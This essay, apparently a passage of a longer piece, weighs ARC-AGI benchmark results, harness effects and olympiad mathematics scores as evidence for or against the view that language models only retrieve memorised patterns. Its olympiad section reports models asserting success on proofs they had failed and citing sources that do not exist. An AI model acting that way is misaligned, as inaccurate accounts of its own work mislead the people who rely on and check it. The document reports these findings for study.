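Plain language models did very badly. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that developers made their models more than 10,000 times larger in between. One small language model had reached 35% by June 2024, but Chollet pointed out that its developer, Jack Cole, had trained it on millions of generated puzzles and then trained it again on the examples in each test puzzle. Chollet said it scored 1% or 2% without that last step.

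Against this background, he told Patel that he doubted a language model would reach 80% within a year. He added that if one did, people would have to look at how it had done so, because training on masses of similar puzzles would not count.

Six months later, on December 20, 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set using 6 samples per puzzle. It scored 87.5% using 1,024 samples per puzzle and about 172 times the computing power. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, which he had told Patel would change his mind, and suggested that it did so by searching through programs written in ordinary language.

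OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles, and gave no further details. ARC Prize had no version that hadn't been trained on these puzzles to compare it with. Three hundred puzzles is far fewer than millions, and Chollet published the training set for this purpose. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company also generated more puzzles.

The cost is also uncertain, because OpenAI never sold this version. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024) noted a figure of $6,677 for the 400 public evaluation puzzles, or about $17 each, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. ARC Prize later used the price of a related model to estimate $26 per puzzle for the cheaper run on the semi-private set and $4,560 for the expensive one. Chollet and colleagues put these costs at $200 and $20,000. By any of these estimates, o3 cost more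 than a person, whom ARC Prize could pay about $5 per puzzle.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one that scored 87.5%. It scored 53% at its medium setting, which is still ten times GPT-4o's score.

ARC-AGI-1 was also a weaker test than Chollet had intended. The best entry in the 2020 contest solved 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by trying huge numbers of simple programs until one fitted the examples. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence, though this doesn't make retrieval a better explanation, since trying programs one after another is a form of search.

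### A harder set of puzzles

Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take only one or two steps of reasoning, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to require several rules at once, or a series of steps that each depend on the one before. In one puzzle, small rectangles with holes serve as a key. A rectangle with two holes, for example, gives the colour for every shape with two holes. The solver has to discover that the rectangles are a key and then apply it.

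In testing, 407 people attempted the candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 and took 2.7 minutes on average to complete one. Each puzzle in the scored sets was solved by at least two people, which is the basis for the common statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. The 100% figure is for the group as a whole, but individual attempts succeeded 75% of the time, averaged across the puzzles.

In December 2024, Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power. The released version of o3 scored 3.0%, and no other model did better in ARC Prize's May 2025 results. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise.

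The scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize measured the first two in the table below, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports the second. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from AI Stats, a site that collects test results, which attributes the Claude score to ARC Prize's private data. The GPT-5.4 Pro score comes from IntuitionLabs, and the GPT-5.5 score from There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* page.

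| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | spring 2025 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 85.0% |

The best models score above the 75% success rate of the human attempts, although the comparison is loose because the models get two tries at each grid. A harness from the company Poetiq, software that had Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly, raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

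The contest had a much smaller computing budget, and its entries could not call commercial models. The winning team of 2025, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page set a target of 85% for 2026, the last year of the contest in this format. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that four teams passed the target. These systems ran offline on hidden puzzles, so nobody could have trained them on the answers. But Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and methods that adapt a system to each puzzle, so Chen's score is weaker evidence about language models than the scores in the table.

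### Right answers from the wrong rule

A solver can produce the correct grid without finding the rule the puzzle's author intended. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, measured how often this happens on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around ideas such as "inside and outside". The researchers asked three reasoning models for both the grid and the rule, then judged each rule by hand.

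In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the least frequent colour numbers and took the second smallest, which happened to be right.

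With Python tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people on their first attempt. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is probably a little low, because the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. Excluding those rules raises it to about 9%. On that basis, o3 gave both the correct grid and the intended rule on 55% of the puzzles, a clear but not drastic deficit compared with about 67% for people.

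The comparison is not quite fair to the models either. People saw coloured pictures, while the models received the colours as digits, which have an order that colours lack. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they worked from digits. When the models received pictures instead, o3's score without tools fell from 77.1% to 5.6%. Patel had suggested in 2024 that models trained on images would do better on ARC, but these models did far better with text.

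The shortcuts show that o3 and competing models often miss the abstraction a person would see, but they are poor evidence for retrieval. Gemini's sorting rule depends on accidental features of one puzzle's examples, so it is hard to see how the model could have retrieved it from memory. The model seems to have built an incorrect rule from the examples, using general-purpose operations such as sorting and counting.

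### Familiar digits

In the same study, Beger and colleagues ran what amounts to a renaming test for ARC. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle logically unchanged, and ran GPT-5.2 twice on the public evaluation sets. Its average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, so it kept about 82% of its successes on the first set and 66% on the second. On renamed Blocksworld problems, o1-preview had kept 54% of its successes and GPT-4 less than 1%.

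GPT-5.2 evidently benefits from familiarity with ARC's usual format. It may also have memorized some of the puzzles in their numerical form, since they are public. But it still solved most of the same puzzles when the format changed.

ARC Prize found a different sign of familiarity when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those digits. In their 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model's training. Knowing the colour code does not tell a model the rule of a hidden puzzle, but they argue that a reasoning model can now overfit to a test without memorising any of its answers, if the public and hidden puzzles are similar enough. They cannot say how much this raises the scores.

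### Using a rule more than once

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell) tested whether five 2026 models could do more with a rule than fill in one grid, as someone who understood the rule should be able to. For each public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle, the models also had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. They got 63% to 89% of the ordinary grids right but passed all five further tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, the models passed all five on 1% to 8%.

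Some of this drop is due to arithmetic, because a solver with an 80% chance on each of five independent tasks would pass all five only 33% of the time. The models mostly ran at low reasoning settings. The study has no human scores on the five tasks, so nobody knows how far a person's score would fall.

The researchers also report that models contradict themselves. When a model had written a correct program but got one of three other tasks wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. But a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, and the same would be true of a person who understood the rule and made a slip.

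Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested consistency more directly by generating 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best openly available model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. The model often seems to have found a rule that was only partly right, or to have applied the right rule unreliably.

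They also examined the vectors inside the model after it had processed the examples. Puzzles that required the same kind of operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar vectors even when the grids looked different. For a given puzzle, a random puzzle with the same operation had a closer vector than a random puzzle with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure barely changed when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. This suggests that the model represents the operation a puzzle requires as well as how the puzzle looks, although they have not shown that it uses this information to answer.

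### Networks with nothing to remember

Very small networks that have never processed internet text can also solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, that scored 44% on the public evaluation set after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. It trained from scratch on the puzzles' examples, with the test answers hidden, and learned a separate vector for each puzzle. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, reached 45%. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and trains on one puzzle at a time, solved 20%.

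These networks cannot be retrieving answers from the web, and nobody would call them general reasoners. A score of about 44% on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence for either side of the dispute, though it does show that fitting a network to the examples is enough to solve many of the puzzles.

The same approach does much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where Vakde's network scored 7% and the Tiny Recursive Model 8%. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports 13.33% on the public set for a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that fit the examples. The leading language models reached 70% to 85% in 2026.

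### The verdict on grid puzzles

Chollet's June 2024 forecast ruled out no outcome, so it cannot strictly fail, but later results went against his doubts. An unreleased version of o3 scored above 80% within six months. Publicly available models took longer, and the best one in ARC Prize's May 2025 results, the released o3, scored 53%. Chollet had made an exception for models trained on masses of similar puzzles. Whether it applies to o3 or its successors is untested, because their developers keep the training data secret.

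The forecast rested on the claim that language models cannot put together a new method for a puzzle unlike those in their training data. This claim held for the models of its day, correctly predicting a low score like GPT-4o's 5%, but not for later ones. Chollet himself accepted that o3 had overcome this limit, and the 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-2 are much harder to attribute to brute force or a few reusable tricks. The symbol test still supports a weaker claim, that reasoning models do noticeably better when a puzzle comes in a familiar format.

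## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on March 25, 2026, is a collection of simple video games. Unlike ARC's grid puzzles, the games come without worked examples or a clear task, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presented the games as a test of whether AI can "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt in unfamiliar situations".

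### The games and the score

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move, and nothing happens between turns. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes a game called ls20 in which the player moves through a maze. Stepping on a switch changes an icon in a distant part of the screen, and the player has to notice the change and work out why it matters.

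The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the designers, including Chollet, tried to keep the games unfamiliar. They left out words, numbers and recognisable symbols, and tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games. They also compared the games with each other, and treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This rule is lenient, because two games that take 100 lines each to solve separately would pass if a shared program took 110 lines, even though they would have nearly everything in common. Secrecy is a better protection. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the other 110 are harder and mostly use different mechanics. Half of those 110 are semi-private, and the other half are for ARC Prize's contest.

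Ten members of the public tried each game. As with ARC-AGI-2, the human score of 100% means only that at least two people solved each game. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who finished it, divides that by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that matches the median on level 1, needs twice as many actions as the median on level 2 and then gets stuck scores 1/15 + (2/15 × 1/4), or 10%, for the game.

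ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, just before the cut-off, would score 0.27%. A model that scores below 1% may therefore have made some progress, but not much.

### What the designers expected

The technical report describes non-reasoning language models almost as the approximate retrieval view does, as "limited to memorization and interpolative retrieval of patterns found in their training data". But by 2026, Chollet and the other designers no longer thought this of reasoning models. They accepted that these models had some ability to handle new tasks, but argued that it still depended on the models' knowledge and on task-specific training, which now used chains of reasoning instead of the task data. In their view, such a model can automate a field only if it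 already has good knowledge of the field and its answers can be checked exactly.

They stated in advance that to beat the test, a system would have to use actions at least as efficiently as humans, averaged over private games it had never played. ARC Prize later recalled expecting that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than a person.

The first results fitted these expectations. At launch, ARC Prize announced a score of 0.26% for the leading models. In the April revision of the report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 a month before the launch.

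The failures often looked like retrieval, too. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recorded games by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models kept mistaking new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated the game ls20 as Breakout and wasted its actions testing that idea. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 never dropped that assumption.

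People also compare a new game with games they know. Unlike people, these models kept a comparison after the game had contradicted it, or switched to another before testing the first. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the mirror effect but then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This is the best evidence in the ARC-AGI-3 results for a retrieval account, although something else may have caused part of GPT-5.5's trouble.

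### Keeping the model's earlier reasoning

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. OpenAI was puzzled by its model's low score and examined the harness, the software that passes the grids to the model and carries out its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

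That limit leaves room for at most 42 grids in the history, because each grid has 4,096 cells and each cell takes at least one character. The median person needs about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so if a model needed the same number, its first moves would drop out of the history before it finished.

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol again with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaced old parts of a long history with a summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The result comes from the company whose model had done badly, and it covers only the easier set of games. But the settings contain no information about any game, so they can only have helped the model use information it had gathered itself.

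Banwait argues that the main obstacle is reading the grid. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. Given rows of numbers, it failed after 200 to 300 actions. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and six when it also had a description of the layout and could run Python. A person needs about ten. He ran this comparison only once, on one level. The model also solved a harder level in six actions after a briefing on what the objects were and how they worked. But the briefing contained much of what the player is supposed to discover, so this result is better evidence about inferring rules than about reading grids. Later systems finished whole games from text grids alone.

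### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two ways on the semi-private games. Under the Standard harness, the model receives the current grid and the record of its earlier turns, reasons privately, and writes a reply containing its next action and any notes for later turns. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply to the record but discards the private reasoning, so the model loses any thought it did not write in the reply.

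The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. These keep the model's private reasoning available on later turns, though ARC Prize cannot read it, and summarise the history when it gets too long, which is called compaction. The model still has to discover the rules and the goal.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. In the games it solved with both, Astra ran faster and used about half as many tokens with the adapter. With the adapter and its maximum reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median excludes people who never finished the level, so the comparison is with the more successful testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid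 people roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

The reasoning setting made little difference with the adapter. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings, including "none". With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it scored higher at "none" than at "low". Being able to build on earlier moves evidently mattered much more than thinking longer before each move.

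The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those that Faisal reports from its December results. All scores are for the semi-private games.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
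| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller models remained far behind on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests. Doing well on grid puzzles therefore does not guarantee doing well in these games. The gap could come from training on many ARC-like puzzles, which the designers suspect happened with the older tests, or from the difficulty of keeping track of a long game.

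### Which score counts

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that every model plays under the same conditions, and that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with them. The Standard harness also limits how much the developer's surrounding software can contribute to a score. The technical report warned that a harness designed for these games can contain human solutions to them. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. The builders of that harness had worked with only three of the public games.

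The argument for the adapter is that people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize's human testers did not have to rely on notes written before each move, and they might have done much worse if they had. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness partly measures how well a model performs without it.

Chollet accepted much of this after OpenAI's July post. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

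The Standard score is better for ranking models from different companies. The adapter score is more informative about whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, because the adapter preserves the model's own discoveries and adds none. The choice of score doesn't change the answer much, because Astra's 62.7% is already very hard to explain if Astra can only match new games to old ones.

### How much the surrounding system contributes

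NVIDIA (2026) reported an even larger jump in August. Its agent system, AVO, completed all 183 levels of the public games with Claude Opus 5 and scored 100%, whereas ARC Prize had measured about 30% for the same model. AVO keeps a memory across sessions and has a supervisor that redirects the main agent when it stops making progress. NVIDIA originally built it to speed up code for graphics chips. The model succeeded even though it received each grid only as text, which counts against Banwait's view that number grids are the main obstacle, at least for stronger models.

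As NVIDIA points out, the rise from 30% to 100% does not measure AVO's contribution. The 30% came from the harder semi-private games and a different reasoning setting. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio applied to Opus 5, it would have scored about 51% on the public games without AVO. This rough estimate suggests that the easier games account for a good part of the gain.

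Scores on the public games are also weak evidence in general. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves, to show that a perfect score doesn't require intelligence. Still, Strands Agents, the maker of an open-source toolkit for AI agents, reports 99.95% with Opus 5 and its own general harness. This makes it less likely that AVO's result was a fluke.

If these agents did work out the rules of the games, the ability must have come largely from Opus 5. Memory can preserve a discovery and a supervisor can prompt the model to try something else, but neither contains the rules. A low score under a bare harness is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot infer rules, which weakens the case for explaining the spring results as retrieval, especially for GPT-5.5, which kept abandoning good ideas. OpenAI found the loss of earlier reasoning when testing GPT-5.6 Sol,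 but GPT-5.5 had also played under the standard harness.

### Astra's notes on the games

ARC Prize could read the notes that Astra chose to carry forward, and they were unusually precise. Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. One plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. Other notes listed the coordinates of the button for each operation.

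In a separate test with a tool for running code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A further program compared predictions with what happened in the game. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had mostly lacked this step in the spring.

A defender of the retrieval view can explain the form of these notes. Code, coordinates and abbreviations are common in training text, so Astra could have retrieved the habit of writing this way. The content is harder to explain, because the fact that a certain button lengthens a certain mechanism was not in any general text about games. The model had to learn it by pressing the button, and then combine several such facts into a plan. Chollet told Patel in 2024 that language models could not put together new programs in this way.

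A defender of the retrieval view could say instead that Astra retrieved a general method for exploring games: list the objects, try each control, record what changes and plan from the record. That may well be true, but if retrieval includes methods this general, the view no longer predicts failure on unfamiliar games.

A more serious objection is that companies beat such tests by training models on large collections of similar games. The technical report raises this concern, and in July, before Astra's results, a reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argued in a comment that even a score of 100% would therefore be irrelevant. OpenAI had more than five months between the release of the public games and Astra's test, and outsiders do not know what it trained the model on. Google and Anthropic reached similar scores within about ten weeks of OpenAI, which could mean that general ability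 had improved or that all three companies had trained their models for the test.

Even if the models had practiced on similar games, that practice would have had to teach them something that transfers, because the semi-private games share few mechanics with the public ones. The notes also don't prove how Astra chose its moves. One could test this by adding a false rule to the notes and checking whether Astra's play changes, or by swapping what the controls do halfway through a game. ARC Prize reports neither experiment.

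### The verdict on ARC-AGI-3

The expectation that AI would need many more actions than people was wrong, as ARC Prize acknowledges. The broader claim that reasoning models cannot master games outside their training held for the models of spring 2026. It failed for the autumn models, unless their developers had trained them on large numbers of similar games, which no one has tested. ARC Prize wrote that "Astra clears this bar", meaning that Astra could build working models of unfamiliar games and reach goals without instructions.

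ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Those tasks would test a different claim from the one that language models can only apply remembered templates. If that claim were true, Astra should have scored near zero on the secret games in ARC-AGI-3, but it scored higher.

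## Olympiad mathematics

ARC Prize keeps most of its games secret so that developers cannot train models on them. Mathematical olympiads have a similar safeguard, because organisers set new problems each year and keep them secret until the contest. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students attempt six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day for three problems. They must write complete proofs, and experts award up to seven points per problem, so a perfect score is 42.

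Olympiad problems are new, but most can be solved with a stock of recurring techniques, which contestants learn by training on past problems, sometimes for thousands of hours. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* distinguishes between the background knowledge, depth (the number of steps) and creativity (coming up with something new) that a problem requires. Problems 1 and 4 may be routine for a competent undergraduate, while 3 and 6 can be very hard even for professional mathematicians. A system that retrieves whole solutions should fail on all six. A system that retrieves techniques could solve the routine problems but should fail on any that need an idea outside that stock.

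### What the sceptics said

Proponents of the retrieval view were vaguer about olympiads than about planning, and the statements quoted here don't rule out any olympiad score. In June 2024, Chollet told Patel that models could pass the reasoning benchmarks of the time by memorising "a finite set of reasoning patterns" and reapplying them. When Patel brought up GSM8K, a set of school word problems on which models scored about 95%, Chollet called it a memorisation benchmark. In April 2025, Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues wrote in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that most documented advances of reasoning models had come on tasks with formal verifiers. They described the training of these models as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval".

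Other researchers made firmer claims, all about one study. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad and concluded that language models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning". On April 1, van Doorn (2025) wrote in *Proof or Bluff*, a forum thread about the study, that the study supported his argument that complicated mathematical reasoning needs a trusted verifier. He had in mind a verifier like Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He was not sure how strong his argument was.

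Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, responded four days later in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* (2025). Their main complaint was that the models never recognised when they had failed, and they had seen no evidence that better prompts would help. They did not say that models would never solve such problems. Davis had also written a poem, *AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad*, in which machines are "not a patch on human beings", though that might change in less than a decade.

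### Full proofs in spring 2025

The USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on March 19 and 20, 2025, and Petrov and colleagues began testing models within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried each of the six problems four times. Four judges with national olympiad experience graded the proofs, with two judges marking each one. The researchers later added newer models, for a total of eleven. The table shows average points for six of them, and small differences in the totals come from rounding.

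| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | Other four problems | Total (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, May update | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, original | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The other five models averaged 2.0 points or less. Nearly all the points came from the two easiest problems.

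The answer to Problem 5 is much easier to guess than to prove. The task is to find every k for which the kth powers of the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle (the binomial coefficients) add up to a multiple of n + 1, whatever n is. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so its sum is 2 + 2ᵏ, which is a multiple of 3 only when k is even. Even values also work in the next few rows, so one can guess within minutes that the answer is all even k. The guess is right, but a proof has to cover infinitely many rows. No model averaged more than 0.3 points on this problem.

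Models often found a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general, a method that works for guessing answers. Petrov and colleagues link some of the models' odd behaviour to reinforcement learning that rewards a clearly marked final answer. On problem 5, for example, Alibaba's QwQ correctly found that even numbers work, but boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Such training does little to teach a model what a proof requires, so the low scores may show a gap in training more than a limit of retrieval.

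Other failures fit the retrieval view better. Models often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro frequently cited sources that do not exist. The models reported success in every attempt except two, in which o3 stated that it could not give a rigorous solution to problem 2.

### From silver to gold

Google DeepMind had already done much better in July 2024, but not with a language model alone. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported 28 points at that year's IMO, one below the gold threshold. People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof, which combines a language model with the learning method behind DeepMind's chess and Go programs, then searched for proofs in Lean. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, while one of the other solutions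 took three days. During the contest, AlphaProof also kept training on variations of the problems that it had generated.

This result is consistent with the view of Kambhampati, whose group lists the original AlphaGeometry among systems in which a model generates guesses and a verifier selects among them. Davis and Marcus also praised the design, because such a system cannot produce a false proof, though it may fail to find a proof at all.

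The July 2025 results are harder to explain this way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced 35 points, enough for gold, with proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that the model worked under the contestants' time limits with "no tools or internet" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). He also stressed that such proofs run to several pages and are hard to verify (quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a team of three who took two months and used general reinforcement learning methods.

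*DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold* (Davis and Marcus, 2025) reports that IMO coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI hired its own judges. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the organisation could not validate the methods, how much computing power was used or whether humans had helped. DeepMind disclosed that it had given its model a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints for IMO problems.

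Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and scored nothing on problem 6. Twenty-six students did better. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the exam's difficulty was unusually uneven. On a US team coach's difficulty scale, five of the problems rated 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth rated 50, which the coach calls "brutal". A large stock of techniques should help most with easy and medium problems, so this exam was a weaker test of creativity than the gold medal suggests.

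The result was still a large advance. Davis and Marcus note that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best publicly available model in an independent test, averaged 13 points on the same exam. OpenAI's model also left problem 6 unanswered rather than inventing a proof. Scientific American, which interviewed the team, presented this as progress in reducing false claims of success. Davis and Marcus had found this behaviour missing in April, though one unanswered problem cannot show how reliable it is.

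In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as AFP reported in ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). They were Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu, also called RedNote. Chen identifies Xiaohongshu's model as dots-note-3.0 in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Dolinar confirmed Huawei's 42 points in a statement in 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026). NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. Perfect scores were about as rare in 2025, when five of 630 contestants had them, so the 2026 exam was probably not easy.

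Huawei's system is more like DeepMind's 2024 design than like the 2025 models. According to *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026), Huawei built it specially for the contest. It turns each problem into a formal statement and can call outside software for algebra and geometric drawing. Its score is therefore weak evidence of what a language model can do without help.

### Contamination and altered problems

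Keeping the problems secret until the contest protects against memorised solutions only if the model was finished before the problems came out. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only such model to score above 5%. o3, o4-mini and the updated DeepSeek R1 came later, so their training data could have included the solutions, but the pattern of their scores makes a large effect unlikely. Solutions to all six problems were public by then, yet R1 scored nothing on problems 2, 3 and 5. A model that had memorised the solutions should have earned points on these hard problems too.

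Contamination is a greater risk with older contests, whose problems may be in the models' training data. Petrov and colleagues warn that this risk is significant for public sets such as the AIME, a qualifying contest for the USA olympiad that asks only for numerical answers. The best models scored close to full marks on the AIME when most of them scored below 5% on new proof problems. This gap does not measure contamination, because the two sets of problems differ in difficulty and in the kind of answer they require.

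Altering a known problem gives a cleaner comparison. In *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), Gulati, Miranda and colleagues changed variables and constants in 100 problems from the Putnam, an American university contest. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9% on the original problems and almost 20 percentage points less on the altered ones. It kept a little over half of its accuracy, much as it had on renamed Blocksworld.

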